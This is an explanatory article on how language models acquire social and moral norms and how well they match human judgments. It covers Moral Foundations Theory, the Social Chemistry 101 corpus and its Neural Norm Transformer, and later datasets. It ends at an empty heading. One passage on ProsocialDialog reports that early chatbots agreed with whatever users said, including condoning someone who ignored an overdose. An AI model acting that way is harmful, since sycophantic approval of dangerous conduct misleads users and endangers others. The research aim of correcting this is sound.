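# Social and moral norms in language models, and how well they match human judgments across cultures

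## Norms, moral judgments and what it means for a model to match them

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A chatbot asked whether it is rude to run a blender at 5am will usually answer yes, though no programmer wrote that rule down. Researchers in computer science and psychology study how models come to give such answers, and how well the answers agree with what people think, both within one country and across many. They take their vocabulary from social science and philosophy, and some of the confusion in the field comes from terms that sound interchangeable but have different meanings.

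### Norms, conventions, morals and laws

A norm is a group's rule about what its members may, must or must not do in a given situation. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) gives examples ranging from the ban on theft to rules about how close to stand to someone while talking. A social norm is an unwritten, shared rule of this kind.

Life in an apartment building can illustrate the differences between laws, social norms, conventions and moral judgments. A city ordinance that sets quiet hours and a fine for breaking them is a law. Where there is no ordinance, a resident who runs a blender at 5am still gets cold looks in the lift, because there is a social norm against it. Keeping to the right on the narrow stairs is a convention, because keeping left would work just as well if everybody did it. If someone runs the blender to torment a sick neighbour,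 most people would call that morally wrong, and would still do so even if every other tenant joined in.

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes laws, social norms and conventions largely by why people comply with them. The state sets out a law explicitly, including whom it binds and the penalty for breaking it. People usually can't say when a social norm began, and they enforce it informally, through gossip, ridicule and ostracism or through praise and status. A convention hardly needs enforcing because people already have good reason to follow it, as when drivers use the same side of the road to avoid crashes. Following a social norm often goes against a person's immediate interest, so social norms rely on sanctions.

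For Bicchieri, moral norms differ from social norms because people hold to them whatever others do. The test is whether "everyone else did it" works as an excuse. It works fairly well for someone who stopped paying club dues after learning that nobody pays, but not for a soldier who killed prisoners because the rest of the unit did. Bicchieri concedes that the line between social and moral norms may not be sharp, and most of the collections of norms used with language models mix the two freely.

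A moral judgment is one person's verdict that an act is right or wrong, and many such verdicts do not by themselves make a norm. On Bicchieri's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out, people follow a social norm if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too. Those beliefs can be wrong. The psychologist Robyn Dawes reported in 1972 on a group of landlords who were all willing to rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. A survey of these landlords' own views would have missed the objection to unmarried tenants that they expected from others.

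### What people do, what they approve of, and what is right

The word "norm" also has two meanings. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, call what most others approve or disapprove of an injunctive norm, and what most others do a descriptive norm. The two usually coincide, which makes them easy to confuse. To separate their effects, the researchers left a handbill under the windscreen wipers of 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital garage with no bins. They had either littered the floor beforehand or cleaned it. In the littered garage 41% of drivers threw the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. When an accomplice drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill first, the gap widened to 54% against 6%. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same in every condition, and only the evidence of what other people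 do differed.

Written text is an unreliable guide to descriptive norms (what people usually do), because people rarely record ordinary behaviour, such as a neighbour being quiet. It is a much better guide to injunctive norms (what people approve or disapprove of), which are the subject of most of the research on models.

A survey could refute the factual claim that most people in a town disapprove of littering, but not the moral claim that littering is wrong. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) takes the factual approach, collecting people's judgments from the bottom up, and contrasts this with prescriptive ethics, which sets out from the top what should count as right. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) states that language models offer no view on what is actually right or wrong, and that nobody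 should use them for actual advice.

A model's agreement with people measures how accurately it describes their norms, not whether those norms are good. Some communities have norms of honour killing, and a model can report such a norm correctly, but this doesn't show that the killing is justified. The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because a person who asks a chatbot "is it OK to do this?" will probably take the answer as advice, whatever the researchers meant to measure.

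### Moral Foundations Theory

To compare the moral views of two groups, or of a group and a model, researchers need a way to classify them. Many use Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first described in 2004 after searching evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology for concerns that recur across societies. They chose five, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). According to the theory, as *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) presents it, these concerns are available to people everywhere, cultures build different moralities on them, and moral judgments come mostly as quick intuitions.

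In 2015, Scott Clifford and colleagues wrote a set of short moral scenarios for American respondents, which Kirgis (2025) later put to models in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. They include a teenage boy chuckling at an amputee on the subway (care), a student copying a classmate's answers in an exam (fairness), an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year (loyalty), and a girl taking the car after curfew against her father's orders (authority). In the purity example, a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner. This harms nobody in any obvious way, but many readers will still think it wrong.

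In moral foundations theory, care and fairness protect individuals, while the "binding" foundations of loyalty, authority and purity hold groups together. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on the binding three. The theory also aims to explain rules that look arbitrary to outsiders. Richard Shweder and colleagues reported in 1987 that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Most Westerners see nothing wrong with either act, but to the Brahmins they broke a rule of purity connected with death.

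The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, from 2011, had 30 items and worked poorly across cultures. Much of the data behind it came from visitors to an English-language website, who are mostly WEIRD. Joseph Henrich and colleagues coined this acronym in 2010 for the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies that supply most subjects for psychological research. When other teams gave the questionnaire to people elsewhere, they often could not show that it measured the same thing in each place. Without that evidence, a difference in scores between two countries may only reflect how people there respond to the items. However, Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, tested a short form in 30 societies and found that the five-part structure held. Atari and colleagues object that this test sorted societies into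 only two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD, when the difference is one of degree.

In response, they developed a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2. They began with 116 candidate statements and cut the list in stages, using respondents in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, before testing 50 of them in 19 populations. The final version has 36 statements, six for each foundation. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and the score for a foundation is the average of its six ratings.

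| Scale | What it covers | A sample statement, paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | Avoiding emotional or physical damage to others | We should care for people in emotional pain |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | Society would have fewer problems if incomes were the same |
| Proportionality | Reward according to merit or contribution | Harder workers should end up with more money |
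| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group, competing with others | Children should learn loyalty to their country |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authorities, defence of tradition | Obedience to parents is an important virtue |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | Chastity is an important virtue |

The main change is that fairness is now split into two scales, one for wanting equal shares and one for wanting deserved shares. Critics had complained that the old theory neglected equality, and others had shown that the two attitudes are separate. A person can want pay to follow effort and also want less inequality.

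A deeper objection is that there are no separate moral foundations. Schein and Gray (2017) argue in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* that people judge an act immoral when they perceive an agent intentionally harming a vulnerable victim. On this view, nobody condemns an act they see as harmless. People who object to the man with the chicken think he is harming someone, perhaps himself or his dinner guests, and liberals and conservatives differ in what they see as harmful. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they say their experiments refuted the rival theory using its own scenarios and definitions.

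Supporters of moral foundations theory replied, also through SPSP, by asking whether a theory that reduces all of morality to harm is too good to be true. They have since drawn an analogy with the senses. Sight and hearing both exist to bring in information about the outside world, yet nobody concludes that there is only one sense. They also cite evidence that people who see failures of self-control as immoral do so mainly out of concern for loyalty, authority and purity, and much less out of concern for care or fairness.

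This disagreement seems to be partly about how broadly to define "harm". If it includes damage to the soul or to the social order, the two theories will often predict the same answers to a questionnaire. The disagreement matters less than it seems to for comparing models with people, because the six scores summarise what respondents endorse whichever theory is right about the mechanism. However, a gap on the purity scale might turn out to be a difference in what people regard as harmful.

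### How a model picks up norms

A model can acquire norms at three stages. In pretraining, developers adjust its internal numbers until it predicts missing or upcoming words well across an enormous body of text. That text contains many judgments of conduct, and a model can better predict how "It was so rude of him to…" continues if it has learned what people find rude. It can therefore pick up the norms of whoever wrote the text without anyone labelling anything as moral. Schramowski and colleagues note that BERT learned mainly from English-language books and Wikipedia and may mirror English-speaking cultures of this century. In the next stage, developers can train the model further on labelled examples. Forbes and colleagues paid workers to write 292,000 "rules-of-thumb", short sentences that each join an action to a judgment of it, and trained a model to produce a fitting one for a new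 situation. Developers also train most chatbots on human feedback, in which raters compare or score candidate answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Few of those comparisons concern specific questions of conduct, such as curfews, but a steady preference for tactful and harmless answers can shift the model's moral judgments too. Some companies also add written principles for the model to follow.

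Once a model is trained, it is hard to tell which stage of training produced a given judgment. Kirgis suspects that labelled examples and human feedback explain why models from one company resemble each other, but says that comparing finished models cannot establish this.

### Three things "match" can mean

A claim that a model matches human judgment can mean at least three different things, and studies often run them together.

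Matching human judgments can mean that the model's own judgment agrees with people's. The researcher asks both the model and a sample of people "How wrong is this?" and compares their answers. The sample is always a particular group, and in much of this research it is American.

Matching can also mean that the model correctly estimates what a named population thinks. The question is then "What share of adults in Egypt would call this wrong?", and the model's own verdict is irrelevant. The landlords each knew his own view but misjudged the others' views. A model could fail in the opposite direction. It might answer that a grieving son may cut his hair whenever he likes, but correctly report that the Brahmins in Shweder's study would condemn him. It would then fail to match them by the first standard while meeting the second. A model trained only on American verdicts might do the reverse, agreeing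 closely with Americans but estimating other populations' views poorly.

The third meaning concerns the spread of opinion. Suppose half of a population rates an act 0 (not at all wrong) and the other half rates it 4 (extremely wrong). A model that always answers "2, somewhat wrong" matches the average of 2 but describes a view that nobody in the population holds.

The usual way of scoring models can hide this. For models that expose the probability of each possible answer, Kirgis computes one expected score from the three likeliest options,

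E = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃,

where each s is a rating from 0 to 4 and each p is the probability the model gives it. A model split evenly between 0 and 4 gets E = 2, and so does a model that is certain of 2. That is harmless if the aim is to compare averages. To study disagreement, a researcher has to keep the whole set of probabilities, or ask the model outright what share of people would choose each rating.

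The same problem arises when comparing countries. If 80% of people in one country and 20% in another accept divorce, a model that estimates 55% and 45% gets the average and the order right but greatly understates the difference between the countries. Agreement across many countries therefore needs separate measures, because a model can score well on a crude one just by identifying the acts that people condemn nearly everywhere.

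## Social Chemistry 101, a corpus of 292,000 everyday norms

Social Chemistry 101 is a collection of everyday social and moral norms in plain English, published in November 2020 by Forbes and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Crowd workers wrote its 292,000 rules-of-thumb in response to 104,000 short descriptions of situations, and each rule has a set of labels. The researchers also used the corpus to train a model, the Neural Norm Transformer, to write rules for new situations. The model is now obsolete, but researchers still use the corpus, and several later datasets reused its rules, situations or format.

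In a talk on the project, Forbes and colleagues illustrated the problem they wanted to solve by giving language models of the time an opening to continue: "Today my roommate used the blender at 5am! I was…" In the continuation from GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, the narrator was in disbelief and found it amazing. The larger GPT-3 produced one narrator who banged on the door and yelled for quiet, and another who got up for a run and wept tears of joy. All three continuations are fluent, but only the angry one fits what most people know about noise and sleep, which is the kind of knowledge the corpus tried to record.

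### How the researchers collected the rules

The situations came from four sources. The researchers took 30,000 post titles from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, and 32,000 from another Reddit forum, r/confessions, where people own up to things they have done. They added 30,000 sentences from ROCStories, a corpus of very short stories about everyday life, and 12,000 titles from the archive of the American advice column Dear Abby. Each situation is about one line long, such as "saying no to being a bridesmaid at a friend's wedding".

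People rarely ask a forum about routine behaviour such as saying good morning, so the forums and the advice column supply mostly conflicts, embarrassments and doubtful cases. The stories include some uneventful behaviour.

The researchers then showed each situation to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked for one to five rules that it brought to mind. Each rule had to explain something basic about social norms, make sense to a reader who had never seen the situation, and contain a judgment and an action. In "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", the judgment is "it's rude" and the action is running the blender at 5am. The researchers also asked workers to avoid vagueness and excessive detail, and to write distinct ideas instead of stating one idea both positively and negatively ("sharing is good" and "not sharing is bad").

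Some rules don't follow the format. *social chemestry 101*, a copy of the dataset on the website Hugging Face, has a column that flags faulty rules. "Don't be greedy" is flagged, presumably because it is a command with no separate judgment.

One situation usually evokes several rules, and they can support different judgments. The paper's example is "punching a friend who stole from me". The rules for the narrator are that injuring people is unacceptable and that it is OK to want revenge, and the rules for the friend are that people shouldn't steal and that betraying a friend is bad. The injury rule counts against the punch, while the revenge rule partly excuses it, although the two are compatible because wanting revenge is different from taking it. The corpus shows which considerations people raise about the punch, but not how to weigh them or whether the punch was justified.

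Other situations produce rules that directly contradict each other. For "asking my boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex", one rule is that it's okay to ask a partner to stop doing something that makes you uncomfortable, and another is that it's wrong to tell anyone whom to spend time with. The researchers kept both because they wanted to record people's judgments.

### Taking a rule apart

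In the last step, workers analysed the rules by copying out each rule's action and judgment, then choosing labels for them. The researchers called each analysis a breakdown and collected 365,000 of them. The breakdowns outnumbered the rules because some rules went to several workers, including 400 that went to 50 workers each. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) later used those 400 rules to test language models.

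Each breakdown covers 12 attributes, and the main ones are these:

| Attribute | What the worker chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Category | Morality or ethics, social norm, advice, or a plain description ("it is what it is") |
| Moral foundations | Any of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, or none |
| Target | The person in the situation to whom the rule applies |
| Anticipated agreement | Under 1%, about 5–25%, about 50%, about 75–90%, or over 99% of people |
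| Agency | Whether the action is something a person does or something a person feels or undergoes |
| Social judgment | Very bad, bad, expected or OK, good, very good |
| Cultural pressure | Five steps, from strong pressure against to strong pressure for |
| Legality | Legal, tolerated or illegal |
| Taking action | Whether the person in the situation is actually doing the thing, from "explicitly not" to "explicit" |

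For the reluctant bridesmaid, a worker wrote that people should take part in the big events of their friends' lives if asked. Another worker classed this as a social norm about loyalty, aimed at the narrator, and estimated that 75–90% of people would agree with it. This second worker also marked strong cultural pressure to take part and noted that the narrator was explicitly not doing so.

### Why workers copy the judgment and guess at agreement

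For the "social judgment" label, workers were instructed to transcribe the judgment in the rule, whether or not they shared it, and to record any doubts under "anticipated agreement".

If a labeller who thinks wanting revenge is wicked read the rule "it is OK to want revenge" and entered "bad", the corpus would pair a sentence containing "OK" with the label "bad". A model would then learn that the wording of a rule is a poor guide to its meaning. The label would also record the labeller's opinion instead of the rule writer's. Copying the judgment stated in the rule avoids both problems, and a low estimate of agreement still shows that the rule looked odd to someone. One worker wrote that your friends are expected to delete any photos that make you look bad, and another estimated that fewer than 1% of people would agree.

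A drawback of the method is that it never records what workers themselves think of one another's rules. Anticipated agreement is a guess about other people. Like the landlords in Robyn Dawes's study, a worker can misjudge what others think, and so mark a rule as widely accepted while privately rejecting it. A worker's disagreement shows up in the data only if the worker assumes that many others share it.

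The labels in the Hugging Face copy also show that workers did not always stick to transcribing. For the rule that it is okay to need space from family, the labeller marked the action "bad". For the rule that it is wrong to be angry with a partner over money, the labeller marked the action "expected or OK". In both cases the labeller guessed that only half of people would agree with the rule. These could be slips, but it looks more like the labellers recorded their own disagreement in a column meant to exclude it.

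Guesses about how many people agree with a norm can also reflect the labeller's own culture. In response to "not cutting my son's hair", a worker wrote that it's wrong not to get your children haircuts, and the labeller put agreement at over 99%. Observant Sikhs, who leave their hair uncut as a religious duty, would disagree. Nearly all the workers had lived in the United States for at least ten years, so the agreement label is better evidence of what seems obvious to Americans than of what people worldwide accept.

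For a later dataset, *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) asked American workers what percentage of people "globally" would agree with each rule, on the same five-step scale. The workers' guesses had a correlation of only 0.17 with the reference labels, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A trained classifier reached 0.44. Correlations are lower when most answers fall at one end of a scale, and few rules here received the three lowest ratings, so 0.17 probably exaggerates the disagreement. It still suggests that a single worker's guess tells us little and that averages over many workers are safer.

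### The Neural Norm Transformer

To build the Neural Norm Transformer, the researchers took existing language models and trained them further on the corpus. Let *s* be a situation, *r* a rule, *a* the action in the rule and *b* the labels. The goal is to model

p(r, a, b | s),

which is the probability of a particular rule, action and set of labels, given the situation. The chain rule of probability splits this into pieces that a language model can produce one after another, for example

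p(r, a, b | s) = p(b | s) × p(r | s, b) × p(a | s, b, r).

In words, the model picks labels that suit the situation, writes a rule that suits both the situation and the labels, and then states the action. The equation also holds for any other order of these steps.

A language model handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To fit the labels into this row, the researchers gave every label value a token of its own, so that "strong pressure against" becomes one symbol. They used separator tokens to mark where the situation ends and where the labels and the rule begin. Training then works as it does for ordinary text. If the whole row is x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the model adjusts its internal numbers to reduce

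L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

and so to give a higher probability to each token that actually came next.

By changing what comes first in the row, the researchers could train one model on several tasks. Forbes and colleagues list five for rules, where b_r stands for the labels that belong to the rule:

| Objective | Given | The model produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p(r \| s) | A situation | A rule |
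| p(b_r \| s) | A situation | Labels |
| p(r \| s, b_r) | A situation and labels | A rule that fits the labels |
| p(b_r \| s, r) | A situation and a rule | Labels for that rule |
| p(r, b_r \| s) | A situation | Labels and a rule together |

A model can use the labels to generate a rule in two ways. Under p(r, b_r | s), it chooses its own labels and writes a rule consistent with them, so it can pick an easy combination, such as "bad" and "care" for a punch. Under p(r | s, b_r), someone else supplies the labels, which makes the task harder. For the same punch, a user might ask for a rule that concerns loyalty and describes something good, and the model could write that it is good to forgive a friend. Supplying the labels would be useful to anyone who wanted to see a situation from several moral perspectives.

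The researchers scored adherence, meaning how well the rules fitted the labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average over attributes was 0.67 when the model chose the labels and 0.63 when it was given them.

### Relevant rules, weak control

Human raters also scored each generated rule's relevance to its situation from 1 to 3. Rules from T5, a Google model, averaged 2.77 and those from GPT-2 XL averaged 2.65, compared with 1.20 for rules picked at random. T5's average was 87% of the way from the random average to a perfect score.

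The model did much less well on moral foundations. Its generated rules scored 0.79 for adherence to the intended foundations, compared with 0.75 for random rules. By the same calculation, the model closed only 16% of the gap between random rules and a perfect score.

A random rule can score this well because most rules involve only one or two of the five foundations. For example, a rule about care and an unrelated rule about loyalty share no foundation, but fairness, authority and sanctity are absent from both, so they match on three of the five if absences count. The baseline of 0.75 suggests that shared absences did raise the scores. A system that ignores the situation completely could therefore score almost as high as the model's 0.79. There is little evidence that the model could write a rule from a chosen moral angle, although it had learned to write one on the right subject.

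The presenter of the talk gave letter grades to some of the model's sample outputs. For "Paying off my husband's loans without asking", the model wrote that partners should agree on how to handle the family finances, which earned an A. For "tattooing my boyfriend while he was sleeping", it wrote that it's wrong to do something that could hurt your significant other. That got a C+ for being too generic, since a worker had identified the actual problem, which is leaving a permanent mark on someone without their consent. The model also got an A, which seems generous, for responding to "I decided to throw all my bait into the water" with a rule that it's OK to take part in a game of chance.

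### The news headline test

The researchers also tried using the model for social science research. They ran it on 50,000 news headlines, treating each headline as a situation, and checked whether the moral foundations it predicted varied with the political leaning of the news source. Moral Foundations Theory gives some reason to expect that they would.

The coefficient was −0.050 for fairness and 0.026 for loyalty. Both were statistically significant, and their signs fit the theory, with fairness leaning left and loyalty leaning right. But the effects are tiny. If we read the coefficients as correlations, political leaning accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in fairness and 0.07% of the variation in loyalty. With 50,000 headlines, the standard error of a correlation is about 1/√50,000, or 0.0045, so even 0.026 is nearly six standard errors from zero. With a sample this large, almost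 any difference will be significant, including one that arises because left-leaning and right-leaning outlets cover different subjects.

The model's labels therefore reflect a known political difference, but too faintly to be useful for guessing the politics of a newspaper from its headlines, or of a single headline. The test also can't show whether the difference is faint because the headlines hardly differ in moral content or because the model is bad at detecting it. The model's weak adherence score for moral foundations makes the second explanation quite plausible.

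All of these results are now historical, since T5 and GPT-2 XL date from 2019 and producing a sensible rule about a blender is no longer a serious test of a language model. More recent experiments test whether models can apply norms or work out unfamiliar ones. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) tested models including versions of GPT-4o, though not the strongest models of 2026, on described scenes. Listing the relevant norms in the prompt raised average accuracy to 70.51%, which suggests that missing knowledge was part of the problem, but the models still got almost three in ten cases wrong.

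In *SCENE* (2026), a model joins a simulated group chat whose other members follow a hidden norm. It has to infer the norm, recognise when the others sanction it for a breach, and change its behaviour. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 deliberately silly norms, such as writing more than 400 words, which the model has to learn from a community's reactions. Since the norms are invented, the model can't have memorised them from its training text. A fixed list like Social Chemistry 101 can't test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar norm, because its rules have been on the internet for six years.

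### What later researchers built on the corpus

Researchers have continued to use the corpus more than the model. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) used the corpus's 29,239 test rules to evaluate classifiers of moral foundations, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) used the corpus as one of five sources of training data for Delphi, a model that generates moral judgments. Other researchers made new datasets from the corpus, mostly to add information missing from the rules.

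Social Chemistry 101 omits what a person should actually do. For *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) gave workers norms from the corpus and had them write short branching stories. In each of the 12,000 stories, a character has a goal and can reach it by keeping or breaking the norm, and each path has its own consequence. The researchers left out controversial norms, so the stories can test whether a model follows an accepted rule but not how it handles a disputed one.

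Adding the norm helped a classifier tell moral actions from immoral ones. When the two actions had nearly the same wording, it was right 80% of the time from the action alone, 87% with the norm, and 90% with the norm, the situation and the character's goal. Adding the consequence raised this to 99%, but mainly because workers tended to write good outcomes for moral actions.

Writing an action that kept or broke a norm as instructed was harder. In one story, the norm is to keep pets on a leash and James wants to tire out his border collie. The basic model had James take the dog on long walks, which achieves his goal, but never mentioned a leash. Human raters judged that 66% of the basic model's actions followed the instruction to keep or break the norm. The researchers raised this to 89% by combining several models so that the choice of action could take likely consequences into account.

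Other datasets apply rules like these to conversation. For the Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems and colleagues collected 38,000 chatbot replies to questions from Reddit and had workers write 99,000 distinct rules about them. Workers could search Social Chemistry 101 for examples while they wrote. The rules often conflict, as they do in Social Chemistry 101. For example, a chatbot that claims to smoke marijuana for its anxiety breaks a rule against illegal acts but follows one that allows any medical treatment that works.

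The researchers also tested whether a model trained on Social Chemistry 101 could do this job. Its rules averaged 3.68 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.03 for the same kind of model trained on the new corpus, and 64% of them were well formed, compared with 89%. Some of the difficulty arises because the meaning of a reply depends on the question. "I discovered how much I love my sister" is innocent on its own, but not as an answer to a question about one's latest romantic interest.

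Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) built *ProsocialDialog*, a set of 58,000 dialogues, because they wanted chatbots to object when a user describes doing something harmful. Chatbots at the time tended to agree with whatever users said. For example, replies from GPT-3 and two others condoned a speaker who saw someone overdose and told nobody. The researchers took troubling situations from Social Chemistry 101 and two other datasets and used GPT-3 to write the troublesome speaker's lines. Workers then wrote constructive replies based on rules-of-thumb.

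Workers on ProsocialDialog could write their own rules or select from a list. For situations from Social Chemistry 101, the list contained the original human rules, but for situations from one of the other datasets, it contained rules generated by a model from Forbes and colleagues. Some of the norms in ProsocialDialog are therefore a model's imitations of what American workers wrote in 2020, approved by a second worker, so the two datasets are not fully independent evidence of what people believe.

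Rules in Social Chemistry 101 have to make sense on their own, so they cannot depend much on circumstances, though norms often do. For example, drinking coffee in a café is fine for a customer but not for the barista on duty. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct response to this weakness. It reverses the original procedure by having workers start from a behaviour and a setting, then supply the roles, ages, countries or other conditions under which people would find the behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. This gave 155,000 norms in 70,000 situations.

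The extra detail made the norms harder to verify. When other workers checked a sample, a majority judged only about half of the annotations fully correct. Some disputes came from differences in what the workers knew. One worker correctly marked honouring one's ancestors as normal at Cambodian New Year, while another, who did not know the custom, marked it as unexpected. All the workers were in the United States, so a norm could specify a country even if nobody from that country had written or checked it.

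In *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment*, CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues (2023) compared American and Chinese norms. They used Social Chemistry 101 for the American norms and looked for matching situations on Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site. GPT-3 then turned the most popular Chinese answers into rules-of-thumb and compared them with the American rules. Three annotators with at least ten years' experience of both cultures checked the results and corrected GPT-3's classification of how the two rules were related in 38% of cases.

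Of the 3,069 pairs in the final dataset, 35% agreed, 14% contradicted each other and 51% were unrelated, often because the situations did not really match. Among the related pairs, 29% were contradictions. In one contradictory pair, a student tells the teacher that a classmate cheated on a test. The American rule is that it's wrong to be a tattle-tale, while the Chinese rule is that there is nothing wrong with reporting a cheat.

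The 29% is an unreliable measure of how far Chinese and American norms diverge, because each comparison is between one American worker's rule and a rule from one popular answer on a site whose users are mostly university graduates. Plenty of Americans would report the cheat, and American workers also contradicted one another about the boyfriend and his ex. Isolating the effect of culture would require knowing how often two American rules about the same situation clash, and how often two Chinese ones do.

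## Cultural pressure and assumed legality as separate dimensions

Two labels in Social Chemistry 101 describe outside constraints on a person deciding what to do. Cultural pressure is how strongly a worker feels that the people or culture around them push for or against an action. Assumed legality is whether the worker believes the action is legal where they live, whatever the law actually is. Workers apply both labels to the action alone, without the judgment in the rule.

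### The questions and the scales

For cultural pressure, Forbes and colleagues asked workers, "How much cultural pressure do you (or those you know) feel about" the action? The instructions explained that pressure could come from family, friends, community, culture or society at large, and told workers to go by their own feelings. For legality the question began, "Where you live, how legal is the action". Workers had these options:

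| Scale | Option | Meaning | Example in the instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural pressure | Strong pressure against | Culture frowns on it | Harming an animal on purpose |
| Cultural pressure | Pressure against | Culture generally discourages it | Buying jewellery you can't afford |
| Cultural pressure | Discretionary | Culture is more or less indifferent | Reading before bed |
| Cultural pressure | Pressure for | Culture generally encourages it | Being honest with people |
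| Cultural pressure | Strong pressure for | Culture strongly promotes it | Wearing clothes in public |
| Legality | Illegal | Legal consequences for anyone caught | Theft, murder |
| Legality | Tolerated | Illegal, but police often let it go | Using a phone while driving |
| Legality | Legal | Not illegal | Coughing without covering your mouth |

Each example illustrates one scale, but we can guess where most Americans would put it on the other. Theft is illegal, and there is strong pressure against it. Phoning while driving is tolerated, and most people probably feel some pressure against it. Coughing without covering your mouth is legal but gets dirty looks, so it belongs under "pressure against". Reading before bed is legal and discretionary.

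The legality scale has no option for acts the law requires. Most places require people to wear clothes in public, but the closest label is "legal", which is also the label for reading before bed. The pressure scale covers pressure both for and against an act, so these two acts can get different labels on it.

### Multiplying judgment by agreement

To see how pressure relates to morality, Forbes and colleagues plotted the rules on a graph. They turned the social judgment label into a number from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good) and anticipated agreement into a number from 0 (almost nobody) to 4 (almost everybody). The horizontal position of a rule is the product of the two,

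x = judgment × agreement,

which runs from −8 to 8. The vertical position is cultural pressure. If a worker marks theft as very bad and thinks nearly everyone agrees, theft gets −2 × 4 = −8. If another marks the 5am blender as bad and puts agreement at 75–90%, it gets −1 × 3 = −3.

Most of the points lie along a diagonal. There is cultural pressure against acts that people agree are bad and for acts that people agree are good, and illegal acts cluster in the bottom left corner. Forbes and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as measurements, because the labels only have an order, and "very bad" is not necessarily twice as bad as "bad". Multiplying judgment by agreement also hides differences, since −4 can mean a very bad act on which people are split (−2 × 2) or a mildly bad one that everybody condemns (−1 × 4).

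Some of the points away from the diagonal are acts that people judge strongly but treat as discretionary. The instructions give buying groceries for a struggling neighbour as an example of a "very good" act. With agreement at 75–90% it would score 2 × 3 = 6, but few people feel pressured to do it. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning good but beyond duty. Bad acts can also be judged strongly but carry little pressure when nobody else sees them. One rule in the corpus is that it's bad to feel threatened, and other people can hardly pressure someone over a feeling they don't know about.

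Other acts are morally neutral but subject to strong cultural pressure. Wearing clothes is the best example, because the instructions use it to illustrate both an "expected or OK" act on the judgment scale and an act that people are under strong pressure to do. Its score is 0 × 4 = 0, and it appears in the middle of the plot for moral judgment and at the top for pressure.

However, some of the acts that appear neutral probably are not. A score of 0 can also come from zero agreement. The instructions give "Murdering people is great" as a belief that almost no one holds, and it would score 2 × 0 = 0, the same as getting dressed. Forbes and colleagues also plotted judgment and agreement on separate axes, which avoids the multiplication. But workers copied the judgment from the rule, so a rule that it is OK to steal would enter the data as a neutral act with low agreement and strong pressure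 against it. The researchers describe such points as morally neutral acts that evoke pressure, but at least some may be ordinary wrongs that a rule writer excused.

### Is cultural pressure a descriptive norm?

Forbes and colleagues based the two labels on a distinction from social norms theory. They say legality corresponds to prescriptive norms, or what people ought to do, and cultural pressure corresponds to descriptive norms, which they describe as what people are "socially influenced to do".

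According to Cialdini and colleagues, descriptive norms influence people by suggesting that common behaviour is sensible, while injunctive norms, which concern approval, work through the promise of social sanctions. Cultural pressure seems much closer to an injunctive norm than a descriptive one. McDonald and Crandall's 2015 review, *Social norms and social influence*, gives "normative group pressure" as the established name for conforming to injunctive norms and "informational social influence" for conforming to descriptive ones.

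The works that Forbes and colleagues cite for the distinction include a 1986 study of student drinking by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz. *Social Norms and the Prevention of Alcohol Misuse in Collegiate Contexts* (Perkins, 2002) separates attitudinal norms (shared beliefs about how people ought to behave) from behavioural norms (the most common actions). Neither category is about the law. The 1986 finding that Perkins reports concerns attitudes, both how much drunkenness students accepted and how much they thought their peers did.

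In defence of Forbes and colleagues, what others do is also a social influence. In a second littering experiment, Cialdini and colleagues gave handbills to 358 visitors at an amusement park and varied the number of handbills already on the path. 10% of visitors dropped theirs when there was one on the ground, and about 40% did when there were sixteen. But a visitor asked how much cultural pressure there is about littering would presumably have answered "pressure against" in both cases. The answer options refer to what a culture encourages or frowns on, not to how many people do something, so honesty is under "pressure for" even though people often lie.

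Cultural pressure is therefore better read as an injunctive norm that people feel, and the corpus has no label for how common an act is. Calling legality prescriptive is more defensible, since laws set out what people must do. But "ought" covers far more than the law, since people ought to cover a cough even where no law requires it, and the workers were answering a factual question about their local law.

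### Both labels record beliefs

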